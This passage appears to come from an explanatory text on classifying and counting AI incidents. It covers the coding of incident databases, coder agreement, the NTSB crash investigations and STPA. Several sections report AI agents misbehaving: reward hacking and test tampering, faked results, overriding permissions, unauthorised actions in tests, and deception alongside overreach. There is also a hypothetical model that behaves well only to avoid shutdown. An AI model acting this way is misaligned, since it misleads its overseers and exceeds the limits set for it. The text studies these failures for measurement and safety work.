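The test is harder to apply when the reward comes from people's ratings. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when someone asked how to steal from a shop. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training included few harmful questions and that it learned to be informative in all cases. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, which would mean the objective was wrong. Shah and colleagues leave open which explanation is correct.

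An analyst with access to InstructGPT's reward model could compare its scores for the theft advice and a refusal. A higher score for the advice would show that the reward favoured it, but the reward model might have been trained on few harmful questions. In that case, distributional shift in the reward model would have given the language model a wrong objective, and the analyst would record both classes of problem.

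Evidence from real systems is often weaker than evidence from these games. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that researchers can't yet show conclusively that a model has learned a particular goal, and that in practice a wrong goal may also make a system perform badly. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so those examples don't show how common it is. They also describe a hypothetical model that behaves well in training only because it knows its developers would otherwise shut it down. Its training scores would match those of a model with the intended goal, so good scores couldn't rule out such a model.

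The distinction between lost skill and a wrong goal still matters when choosing a repair. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a system with a better model of the world may pursue a wrong goal more effectively. Better vision would help the agent that got stuck, but would only help the other agent follow the wrong guide more closely. That agent needs training with unreliable guides as well as experts, so that following a guide no longer earns the same reward as finding the right order.

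## Coding many incidents and counting them

A developer can learn what to repair by diagnosing one failure, but not how often other systems fail in the same way. Measuring that requires a large set of incidents and written rules for labelling them, a process researchers call coding. Small differences in these rules can change a total by a factor of hundreds.

### Turning records into a dataset

An analyst first has to choose whether to count reports, events or people, because ten newspapers may report one crash and one lawsuit may concern a thousand people.

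*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three public collections to compare AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to investors. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository list individual incidents, while the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor groups news reports. The researchers counted each harmful event or continuing episode, along with any later lawsuit or investigation, as one incident. After screening the news reports and merging duplicates, they had 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026.

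One database entry can cover far more harm than another. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. They estimated that these entries covered two harmful conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the 2025 total must come from three entries that each summarise many cases. Another three entries report safety tests in which testers drew out the harmful replies, and some analysts would exclude those.

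The analyst therefore also needs a definition of an incident. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, three US agencies (NIST, the NSA and CISA) defined an "SI control incident" (SI stands for super intelligence) in October 2026 as significant uninstructed actions by AI agents that compromise their operator's limits or oversight.

Anyone reusing a dataset should check that its cases really happened. Bajaj tested a list of failure classes on what her abstract calls "50 real-world production incidents", but only 36 are verifiable public incidents, and the full set includes synthetic composites.

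#### The codebook

A codebook defines each label, gives examples and explains in advance how to label hard cases. Allmendinger and colleagues wrote theirs before they started coding, which keeps the labels consistent across incidents. Other researchers develop labels from the incidents themselves, so that they can add labels for kinds of failure nobody expected.

A small pilot is enough to find a classification's main categories, but it misses rare labels. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested this on 3,211 failed runs by groups of AI agents. Random samples of 50 runs contained examples of all 6 main categories and all 11 subcategories, but only 81% of the 26 most detailed labels. Samples of 500 runs contained 95% of those labels, and samples of 2,000 contained 99%. Sycophancy was among the labels that needed the largest samples to appear. If unsafe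 exploration, for example, does not appear in a pilot of 50 incidents, it may just be rare.

The codebook also needs a label for incidents that fit no class. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) sorted 6,639 incidents into 20 kinds of security risk, with an "out of scope" label for everything else, such as a biased hiring tool. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) instead dropped incidents that involved none of the work tasks on its list. Dropping incidents makes a scheme look more complete than it is, so readers need an exact record of what was dropped. *The Quiet Path* reports dropping 66 incidents, but its total fell from 286 to 214, a difference of 72.

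#### Several labels and a confidence rating

Most incidents need more than one label. If each record has a main class and contributing classes, the analyst can publish two totals for each class, one for incidents where it is the main class and one for incidents where it is either main or contributing. If oversight is the main class in 5 of 100 incidents and a contributing class in another 40, its share is 5% on the first count and 45% on the second. Main-class shares add up to 100%, so they suit a chart of what started the failures. The second count is better for deciding where to spend money on repairs, because improving oversight might have helped in all 45 cases.

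Each label should also carry a confidence rating, since public reports rarely contain the objective function or the training data. The OWASP analysis used three language models to label every incident separately, with their agreement serving as a sign of confidence. Comparing the models' labels is useful for finding ambiguous cases, but agreement is weaker evidence that a label is right, because language models can share a mistaken assumption.

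### The AI Incident Database and its schemes

The AI Incident Database collects reports from specialists and members of the public. Several groups have labelled its contents, and they recorded different things.

*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes a scheme for recording the technical causes of incidents. The scheme, called Goals, Methods and Failures, consists of three linked lists. The first covers what the system was for, such as translation or face recognition, the second its technology, such as a transformer neural network, and the third the technical causes of failure, such as "concept drift".

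Annotators work from what they know towards what they have to infer:

1. They read the system's goal from the reports, which nearly always mention it.
2. They look up earlier incidents with the same goal to see which technologies those systems used.
3. They use this and their own expertise to label the likely technology.
4. They look up earlier incidents with that technology and label the likely causes of failure.

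They link each label to a passage in a report, explain their choice in a comment, and mark the label "known" or "potential".

When Pittaras and McGregor described the scheme, specialists had applied it to 41 incidents, about 12% of the database. They had assigned an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 technologies and 3.78 causes per incident. Of all these labels, 48.7% were "known". Goals are the easiest part to label, so the causes must be less certain than this figure suggests. If every goal label was known, only about 39% of the technology and cause labels were.

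Using earlier incidents to code new ones can also distort the counts. If the first few translation failures are labelled "distributional bias", annotators will be more likely to consider that cause for the next one. The labels are then not independent, and an early mistake can be repeated until it looks like a pattern. An analyst who wants to count causes should have some incidents coded without access to the earlier labels and check whether the totals change.

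CSET's harm taxonomy mostly describes what happened to people. According to Pittaras and McGregor, it records the type and severity of the harm, how the harm fell on different groups, and details such as the system's owner and the sector. It includes a few broad causes, such as robustness failure, but these don't distinguish unsafe exploration from distributional shift.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* records only the harm. Ten of its 13 categories are based on CSET's, and the other three are psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation. A language model reads the reports of each incident and rates the harm in every category on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so anyone counting cases of physical harm has to exclude that level. Because the tracker rates incidents one at a time,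 it misses harm that builds up across many events, such as job losses.

Allmendinger and colleagues also labelled harm, using 24 types of risk from the MIT AI Risk Repository. They combined three of these types into "system failures", which covers systems that fail, make errors or are attacked. This grouping suited their question about companies, but it mixes accidents with attacks.

None of these schemes uses the five problems as its classes. An analyst could recode the causes in Goals, Methods and Failures into the five problems, for instance by filing concept drift under distributional shift. The harm labels can't be recoded this way because they don't record a cause.

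### Measuring agreement between coders

To check a codebook, researchers usually have two coders label a sample separately and compare the results.

Suppose two coders read 100 incidents and decide whether each one involved reward hacking.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 20 | 10 |
| First coder: no | 10 | 60 |

The two coders agree on 80 incidents, or 80%, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. Each coder says yes to 30% of the incidents. If they labelled at random at that rate, both would say yes 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and both would say no 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so they would agree 58% of the time.

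Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the coders covered:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Although the coders in this example agreed 80% of the time, they achieved only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

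The difference is larger for rare classes. Suppose both coders say yes to 2 incidents and no to 88, and each coder alone says yes to 5 of the other 10. Agreement rises to 90%, but kappa falls to 0.23, because two people who say no to nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. They agreed on only 2 of the 12 incidents that either of them said yes to. An average across all labels can hide this, so a study should report kappa for each class.

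#### Published figures

Some of the best-known figures concern multi-agent systems, in which several language model agents share a task and send one another messages. Cemri and colleagues (2025) built MAST, a list of 14 failure modes for such systems. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes its three groups: design faults, such as a missing rule for when to stop; breakdowns between agents, such as ignoring another agent's message; and poor checking of results. According to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), expert annotators developed the list from 150 records of agents at work and agreed with a kappa of 0.88. The full dataset has more than 1,600 records from seven systems for running agents.

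*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) reports much lower agreement on a similar subject. Four experts judged whether agents had established the facts they relied on, for example by confirming a count before stating it. Their agreement was 0.398 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two coders.

| Study | What the coders labelled | Who was compared | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allmendinger and colleagues | All labels, on 100 incidents | A language model and a person | 0.92 |
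| Allmendinger and colleagues | Type of risk | Two language models | 0.88–0.90 |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | Which organisation deployed the system | Two language models | 0.66–0.84 |
| Cemri and colleagues | Failure modes of multi-agent systems | Expert annotators | 0.88 |
| *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* | Work tasks involved, on 100 incidents | A language model and the researchers' consensus | 0.76 |
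| *The Collaboration Tax* | Whether agents had established shared facts | Four experts | 0.398 |

These figures can't be used to rank the studies, since kappa depends on how common each label is and how much the coders had to read. They do show that expert coders don't always agree. Even who deployed a system can be hard to decide. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that the AI Incident Database lists hackers who exploited one of Meta's AI systems as its deployers, alongside Meta.

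The MIT tracker's page says that its language model agrees with expert consensus about as closely as two independent experts agree with each other, but an article is still to come. Until the figures appear, the comparison is hard to interpret, because agreement between experts in the table ranged from 0.398 to 0.88.

A published kappa also applies only to the coders it was measured on. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) reused MAST's definitions and instructions but applied them with gpt-5-mini instead of the original model. The original kappa of 0.88 doesn't show how well gpt-5-mini agrees with experts, so a study like this needs to compare its own model's labels with experts' labels on a sample.

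The second coder should be as independent as possible. Allmendinger and colleagues used two Claude models, which may make similar mistakes, so comparing the models with a person provides stronger evidence than comparing them with each other. Bajaj discloses that her independent annotator wrote a related paper that she cites.

High agreement between coders doesn't make their labels correct. If a news story reports only that a chatbot flattered its users, two coders may both write "reward hacking" because flattery often comes from a bad reward, even though neither knows what the reward was.

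### Reward Hacking in the Wild

In *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* (2026), the website Reward Hacking in the Wild presents 3,607 user reports of AI agents misbehaving. The reports are public posts from GitHub, where programmers report software faults, and from the discussion sites Hacker News and LessWrong. A language model labelled the posts, often giving one post several labels. The site calls them "Reports, not verified events", and its description of the method doesn't mention a second person or model labelling the posts.

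The last column below compares some of its labels with the five problems.

| Label | Reports | Share | Closest of the five problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overeagerness | 1,566 | 43.4% | Often side effects |
| Other misalignment | 1,555 | 43.1% | None |
| Destructive actions | 622 | 17.2% | Any of them, because the label describes damage |
| Sycophancy | 328 | 9.1% | Reward hacking, if training rewarded flattery |
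| Reward hacking | 217 | 6.0% | Reward hacking |
| Metric spoofing | 87 | 2.4% | Reward hacking, if it raised a score |
| Excessive exploration | 84 | 2.3% | Unsafe exploration, but only if the agent was still learning |
| Test tampering | 45 | 1.2% | Reward hacking |

The label "reward hacking" appears on 6.0% of reports, but test tampering and metric spoofing would usually fall under the same class. Adding them raises the share to as much as 9.7%, depending on how many reports carry more than one of these labels. If the class also includes sycophancy, as it did in the diagnosis of the GPT-4o update, the share could be as high as 18.8%.

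*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, the essay that accompanies the corpus of the same name, in effect classes 100% of the examples as reward hacking. It refers to "over three thousand examples of reward hacking in the wild" and puts overeagerness in the same family. It argues that training gave agents more reward overall for finishing a task than for respecting a safeguard and leaving the task undone, so an agent that overrides a permission is still pursuing reward.

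Many agents may well have learned the habit that way, but a user's complaint isn't enough to show it. The wider meaning also groups side effects with reward hacking, although they need different fixes. A better test of the finished program would catch a faked result, but not an agent that had ignored a permission while writing it. Under the definitions used for the five problems, most overeagerness would count as a side effect.

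The leftover category "other misalignment" covers 43.1% of the corpus. Some of those reports carry a second label, but a category that large probably contains several common kinds of failure that the codebook doesn't name. Someone could read a random hundred of the reports and write new labels.

#### How the reports were selected

A failure enters the published corpus only if a user notices it, writes about it on one of the chosen sites, and describes it clearly enough for the classifier to be at least 90% confident. The published figures also leave out posts from X and records from the AI Incident Database, which the project collected but doesn't republish.

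These steps favour some classes over others. A user notices at once when an agent deletes a folder, but a faked result is meant to look like success, or at least looks like success to the grader. Suppose agents delete files in 100 tasks and fake results in another 100. Users notice 80 of the deletions and 20 of the fakes, then post a tenth of those deletions and a twentieth of those fakes. The corpus then contains eight deletions and one fake, so faked results make up only 11% of the reports even though they were half of the failures.

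The 6.0% figure may therefore understate reward hacking compared with more visible failures, though we can't tell by how much from the reports alone. The sites add another bias because programmers use all three heavily, so failures of coding agents are likely to outnumber those of, say, a tool for screening job applicants.

The severity figures also depend on which failures get reported. The classifier rated 40.7% of the reports negligible and 3.4% severe, but people may not bother to post about a trivial failure, and a company that suffers a severe one may prefer to keep it quiet.

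Other collections have their own biases. Mengesha and colleagues write that databases built from news tend to contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or widespread harms. In the OWASP analysis, 6,297 of the 6,639 incidents came from databases of software vulnerabilities and the other 342 from AIAAIC, so percentages for the whole set mostly reflect what security researchers report. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, and 25 of them (57%) involved both overreach and deception. METR was looking for deliberate misbehaviour, so this figure doesn't mean that most overreaching agents deceive people.

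### Why shares are not failure rates

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail. The 6.0% for reward hacking is instead its share of all misbehaviour reports, so it doesn't account for tasks that went well. If the agents had completed a million tasks, 217 reports would mean about one for every 4,600 tasks, and if they had completed 100 million, about one for every 460,000. Neither figure would include failures that nobody reported.

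A category's share of incidents can also rise while a system gets safer. If developers prevented half of the destructive actions and changed nothing else, reward hacking would make up a larger share of the remaining incidents without becoming more common.

Changes in the raw count are also hard to interpret. Mengesha and colleagues separate three things that affect it: how much people use the systems, how often that use causes harm, and how likely anyone is to record the harm.

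| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Harmful conversations | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Total harmful conversations | 100 | 150 |
| Share that someone records | 2% | 8% |
| Recorded incidents | 2 | 12 |

The recorded count rises sixfold, but each conversation is half as likely to do harm. Total harm still grows by half because people use the system more.

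To keep these apart, Mengesha and colleagues start with a precise question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to it, the harmful event to count, and the period. They then estimate harm and exposure separately. If use grows while harm per use falls, as in the table, they call the pattern "mitigating". If both grow, they call it "escalating". They recommend giving no estimate if its plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

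They also argue that trends are more reliable than totals as long as the biases stay the same. That condition is hard to meet in AI. After a widely reported case such as the attack on Hugging Face, more people know what to look for and more journalists want to cover similar incidents, so the share that reaches a database can change within weeks. Missing dates also make trends less reliable. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to company filings and could date 1,036 of them by when the harm began. For the other 865 they had to use the date in the database, which may fall in a later year.

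Controlled tests can give a failure rate because the total number of cases is known. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* labelled conversations between agents whether or not anyone had complained about them. Before the paper's training method was applied, 67.8% of the conversations contained a coordination failure, and afterwards 62.0% did. These rates apply only to three small models on three sets of test problems.

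A rate measured in a test also depends on the test's conditions. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that agents took unauthorised actions against real projects or people in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* cautions that this isn't a failure rate for products on sale, because the testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards.

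Developers can best measure failure rates in ordinary use, because they can draw a random sample from all the tasks their agents perform. If trained coders found faked results in 7 of 1,000 sampled tasks, the estimated rate would be 0.7%, with a margin of error of roughly half a percentage point. The sample would have to include tasks that appeared to succeed, because faked results are most likely to be among them.

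## Looking for causes outside the model

An analysis based on the five problems usually leaves some causes of an incident unexplained, such as a launch decision or a missed warning. Raji and Dobbe (2024) argue in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* that these causes often matter most in real accidents. Their workshop paper tests three of the five definitions on real cases: two car crashes for safe exploration, a privacy lawsuit for side effects, and a cancer-treatment tool for scalable oversight.

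### The Uber and Tesla crashes

Raji and Dobbe treat self-driving cars as a case of exploration because companies improve their software with data from cars on public roads. On 18 March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. On 7 May 2016 a Tesla driver died near Williston, Florida, when his car hit a truck while Autopilot was steering.

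The exploration class describes the danger to the public while a company improves an unfinished product. The companies were experimenting in this way, but neither car was exploring in the strict sense, since neither tried an action to find out what would happen.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined both crashes. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what Uber's software did in the last seconds before impact.

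| Seconds before impact | What the software detected | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Predicted no path and saw no conflict |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Assumed it was stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | A vehicle and an unknown object, in turn | Switched between "stationary" and "moving along the next lane" |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Assumed it was stationary, then moving along the next lane |
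| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's lane | Recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | A bicycle in the car's lane | Sounded a warning and planned a gradual slowdown |

The software never identified the woman as a pedestrian, because Uber's design didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time its classification of her changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't detect that she was walking into the car's path.

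Uber's engineers built in the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash, the software didn't brake hard to make the crash less severe. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking because the two companies' radars might interfere with each other.

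That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to begin responding in time to prevent the crash. About five months earlier, Uber had replaced its two-person crews with single operators, and supervisors rarely reviewed the in-car videos of them.

NTSB gives the probable cause of the Uber crash as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It lists poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributes all three to Uber's safety culture. The pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed. Raji and Dobbe are therefore inexact when they write that NTSB declared Uber's "inadequate safety culture" the official cause.

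Raji and Dobbe's emphasis is still close to that of Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman. IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) quotes him calling the actions of the software and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem".

The Tesla crash had a different mix of causes. A truck turned left across the car's path, and neither the driver nor the car braked. According to Raji and Dobbe, press reports focused on the system's failure to tell the truck's white side from the sky. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) gives the more basic explanation that Tesla hadn't designed the system to detect crossing traffic.

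The NTSB found two probable causes of the crash: the truck driver failed to give way, and the Tesla driver was inattentive because he relied too much on the automation. Autopilot's design contributed by letting him stop paying attention for long periods. Raji and Dobbe discuss the overreliance but leave out the truck driver. They also describe the Tesla driver as too terrified to act, but the NTSB attributes his failure to react to inattention. The two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see and respond to each other.

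Raji and Dobbe compare this case to safe interruptibility, the problem of keeping an off switch working. The Tesla driver could override Autopilot at any time, so testing that control would have revealed no fault. Distributional shift fits the technical part better, because Autopilot was running on a kind of road it wasn't meant for. But Tesla had already told drivers in the manual to avoid such roads, and the car had location and map data that could identify them. The NTSB therefore recommended that manufacturers stop such systems from working outside the conditions they were designed for, which would help even if the software never learned to detect a crossing truck.

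### The Netflix Prize and IBM Watson

Netflix released records of its subscribers' film ratings for the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve its recommendations. Subscribers complained in the lawsuit *Doe v. Netflix* that this exposed private information. Raji and Dobbe use the case to argue that side effects can benefit the people who control a system, and that these people may knowingly put their own interests first. American law protects video records unusually strongly, and Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have agreed to a compromise without that legal pressure. They contrast this with screen addiction, where companies face less legal risk and have changed little.

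The side effects class fits part of the case, because the goal of accurate recommendations leaves out privacy. But the harm came from people's decision to release the data. No recommendation program damaged anything while doing its task, so a penalty in its reward wouldn't have protected the subscribers.

Raji and Dobbe further extend the category of side effects to include harms from producing a model. Face recognition needs millions of photographs of people's faces, poorly paid workers label disturbing material, and large-scale computing harms the environment. These harms would occur even if the finished model behaved perfectly.

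Raji and Dobbe's example for scalable oversight is the Oncology Expert Advisor, a tool based on IBM's Watson that was supposed to recommend cancer treatments. M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on it over five years. By their account, privacy law kept the developers from using patient records, so Watson relied on medical guidelines and published studies. This resembles an oversight problem because it is hard to measure whether patients do better, which is the real standard, and the developers settled for a substitute.

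Raji and Dobbe also argue that Watson couldn't keep up with medicine. In 2018 a new drug for tumours with a particular mutation led doctors to revise lung cancer guidelines, although only four of the 55 patients in the results had lung cancer. That was too few to change Watson's recommendations. Raji and Dobbe write that the programme shut down "as a result", but the article they cite for the shutdown appeared in 2017, before the guidelines changed.

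Accounts of the data also conflict. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, write that IBM did work with M. D. Anderson's leukaemia records but struggled to extract reliable treatment timelines from them. An analyst would need the hospital's documents to decide whether the records were inaccessible or merely hard to use. If they were inaccessible, the class fits poorly, because the developers had no correct check to run more often.

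The harm is uncertain too. According to Raji and Dobbe, no physician trusted the tool enough to use it on real patients, so the known loss is financial. One of their sources is a University of Texas review of how the hospital procured the tool, a subject the five problems don't cover.

### Three conclusions and a reply

Raji and Dobbe first conclude that researchers should study not only flaws in theory but also errors in engineering practice, from defining a task to maintaining the finished system. The Uber crash is a good example, since discarding a pedestrian's earlier positions was an ordinary design mistake.

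They also conclude that safety categories should come from real cases and be open to revision as new cases arrive. Their paper only partly follows this advice, because they started from the 2016 definitions and picked cases that seemed to match. Four chosen cases can show that the definitions miss something, but not how often they do so.

Finally, they want safety requirements to take account of everyone a system affects, not just the designer's intention, and to include ways for those people to object. In Tempe, the public had little say because Arizona didn't require Uber to apply for approval before testing.

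Defenders of the five problems can reasonably reply that it is unfair to criticise Amodei and colleagues for omitting a privacy lawsuit, because they covered only accidents and expressly left privacy, fairness and policy to other work.

The reply doesn't work for the Uber crash, which was an accident by the paper's own definition. Amodei and colleagues include harm from "machine learning-related implementation errors" in that definition, but none of their five classes covers such errors. The omission makes sense in a research plan, because engineers don't need a new theory to fix software that discards tracking records. The limited scope justifies the omission in the 2016 paper, but it doesn't justify using the five classes as a complete tool for diagnosis.

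Raji and Dobbe overcorrect when they write that the causes reported in many such cases are "hardly ever" technical. Uber simulated the Tempe crash with software from September 2018. The newer software identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This was the company's own test, but it suggests that better software could have saved the pedestrian even with a distracted operator.

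### Harm the deployer accepted

The first of the ordered questions is whether the harm was unintended. This can be hard to answer for a company, because different people know different things and because accepting a risk differs from accepting a certain harm. A developer who collects images of millions of faces without consent knows that the intrusion will happen, whereas nobody at Uber is known to have expected a particular death.

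The analyst should find out when the company learned of the danger, what it could have done about it, and who decided to continue. For the Netflix Prize, the answer may depend on the date of each release. Raji and Dobbe cite a 2006 paper on how to break the anonymity of the contest data. After that paper appeared, Netflix had much less reason to believe that removing names was enough to keep the data anonymous.

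Uber trained its operators to deal with people crossing outside crosswalks, so it knew its cars would meet them. It also knew that some operators broke its ban on phones, because it caught 18 of them between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. During the same period, it reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

This is strong evidence that Uber took a risk it should have reduced. It is weaker evidence that Uber accepted the death, because Uber had rules and training meant to prevent deaths, and the NTSB found that the company hadn't adequately recognised the risk of complacency. The crash is best recorded as an accident, with the known risks and their dates listed beside the technical causes.

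A second, similar accident can justify a different answer. After the Williston crash, Tesla made the timing of its warnings to inattentive drivers depend partly on the type of road, but drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. Another driver later died in Delray Beach, Florida, when his Tesla went under a truck. NTSB again found that the truck driver had failed to give way and that the car's driver had relied too much on automation. This time it also cited Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to suitable conditions. Tesla had by then already received a recommendation to set such limits, so it had reason to expect the danger.

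An analyst who concludes that a company accepted the harm should still keep the technical diagnosis. Otherwise, the records would lack technical detail on the faults that companies knew most about.

### Hazard analysis of the whole control structure

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method developed at MIT for finding dangerous interactions among people, organisations and machines. It is based on an accident model by Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) explains that, in this model, most accidents in complex software systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control rather than a broken component. The Tempe crash fits this description. Uber's driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so a search for a broken part would have found nothing.

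*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) outlines the method's four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each part and what feedback comes back.
3. Find the unsafe control actions, meaning commands or decisions that could create a hazard.
4. Work out the scenarios that could cause those actions.

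For Uber's tests, the loss is a death on the road. The control structure runs from Arizona's transport department through Uber's managers and the operator to the driving software and the car. Feedback travels the other way, through warnings to the operator and videos to the supervisors.

In the third step, the analyst considers four ways an action can be unsafe. The NTSB didn't present its findings this way, but they include an example of each.

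| How an action can be unsafe | Example from the Tempe crash | Uber's later change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes a necessary action | Supervisors rarely reviewed the videos of operators | Cameras alert the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds |
| The action itself creates a hazard | Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking | Volvo's system stays on during tests |
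| The action comes at the wrong time | The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact | The software allows for people crossing anywhere, so it can react earlier |
| The action lasts too long or ends too soon | The software held back braking for a full second | The software no longer holds back braking |

The fourth step is to ask why each action happened. Supervisors may have neglected the videos because safety was nobody's main job. Uber's self-driving unit had no dedicated safety manager, and its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also did that work. This possible cause is outside the model, but the repair it suggests, appointing a dedicated safety manager, is as specific as any change to the software.

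STPA produces a list of possible causes, but it can't show how likely each one is. An analyst still needs evidence to decide which of them contributed to a particular accident.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to a published safety argument for an advanced AI system and finds causal factors that an unstructured analysis may miss. Mylius wrote that no leading AI company at the time described in detail a structured way of identifying hazards. He recommends using STPA to check existing measures, such as model evaluations and emergency procedures, not to replace them. The study supports using STPA to broaden a search for causes, but it analysed a hypothetical scenario, so it can't show that the method reduces accidents.

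*Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to a tool that itself uses a language model to perform STPA. The controllers include the language model, the program that validates its output, the gate that releases reports, and the engineer on call. The analysis found that the tool might fail to log a call to the model, email a report while errors were unresolved, or follow a description that someone had tampered with. The paper derives a safety constraint from each hazard.

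Whether classical STPA raises these hazards seems to depend on where analysts draw the system boundary. The paper claims that it never does, but found them using the same four types of unsafe action. Its more useful point is that a safety tool belongs inside the system under analysis. If engineers trust a language model's list of hazards and the list omits one, the tool becomes one of the causes of any resulting harm.

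Such tools are attractive because STPA takes a lot of expert work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* proposes using language models to help with the last two steps, and software to link each safety requirement to the hazard and loss that justify it. Those links let a reviewer check the reasoning behind a requirement, but they can't reveal a hazard that both the model and the engineers missed.

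### How safeguards weaken over time

STPA describes a system's controls at one moment, and accident theory helps explain how those controls get worse over time. Williams and Yampolskiy apply several such theories to AI and recommend examining the properties of the whole system instead of searching for one root cause.

Normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow published in 1984, holds that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a tightly coupled system, trouble in one part quickly affects others. Extra safeguards can increase the risk by adding new interactions. Uber's engineers switched off a working safeguard in the company's cars because two radar systems might interfere with each other. They later solved the problem by changing the frequency of their own radars.

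High reliability theory is based on organisations that avoid major accidents for long periods. These organisations prioritise safety, keep backups, train continually, and let staff close to the work make decisions. After the crash, Uber moved in this direction by creating a separate safety department and letting any employee request a halt to testing.

Williams and Yampolskiy follow earlier researchers in reconciling the two theories through "practical drift", in which daily practice gradually departs from written procedure. A good safety record makes people complacent, and they take shortcuts that seem harmless until an unusual event requires every safeguard to work. Uber's written rules required operators to keep their hands near the wheel and stay off their phones. Its cars had driven the crash route about 50,000 times, which could easily have made close supervision seem unnecessary.

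The theory is easy to apply after an accident, when every shortcut looks like a warning. To avoid hindsight bias, an analyst should measure drift beforehand, for example by checking each month how many videos supervisors reviewed and how often operators broke the rules. Williams and Yampolskiy also note that "inevitable" has limited practical meaning, because the system may be retired before the expected accident happens.

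### Whether the product worked at all

The five problems are easiest to apply to a system that does something well, but the functionality scheme of Raji, Kumar and colleagues starts from the possibility that the system doesn't. They selected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 out of a public collection of more than 800, then repeatedly labelled and regrouped them, ending up with four groups. This method follows the advice to build categories from cases much more closely than "Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited" does.

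| Group | What the analyst should ask | Example | Closest of the five problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Could any system do this with data that exist? | Predicting crime without accurate records of where crimes occur | None, although the system may be optimising a poor proxy |
| Engineering failures | Did the developers design, build and test it properly, with safeguards? | Idaho's formula for disability benefits, for which the developers had to discard two-thirds of the records | Any of them, or none |
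| Failures after deployment | Did new conditions, attacks or unplanned uses defeat it? | Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's face searches | Distributional shift, except for attacks |
| Communication failures | Did the seller claim more than the product could do? | Amazon promoted face recognition with lower confidence thresholds than it later said police should use | None |

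Raji and colleagues class the Uber and Tesla crashes as engineering failures because safety features were missing. They put Watson in two groups, because the available medical data made its task practically impossible and IBM exaggerated what it could do. If that is right, checking Watson's answers more often would have revealed the failure sooner but wouldn't have produced a useful tool. The sensible response was to stop, or to choose a task with better data. Raji and Dobbe give IBM's genomics project as an example of such a task, since genetic records are structured and consistent.

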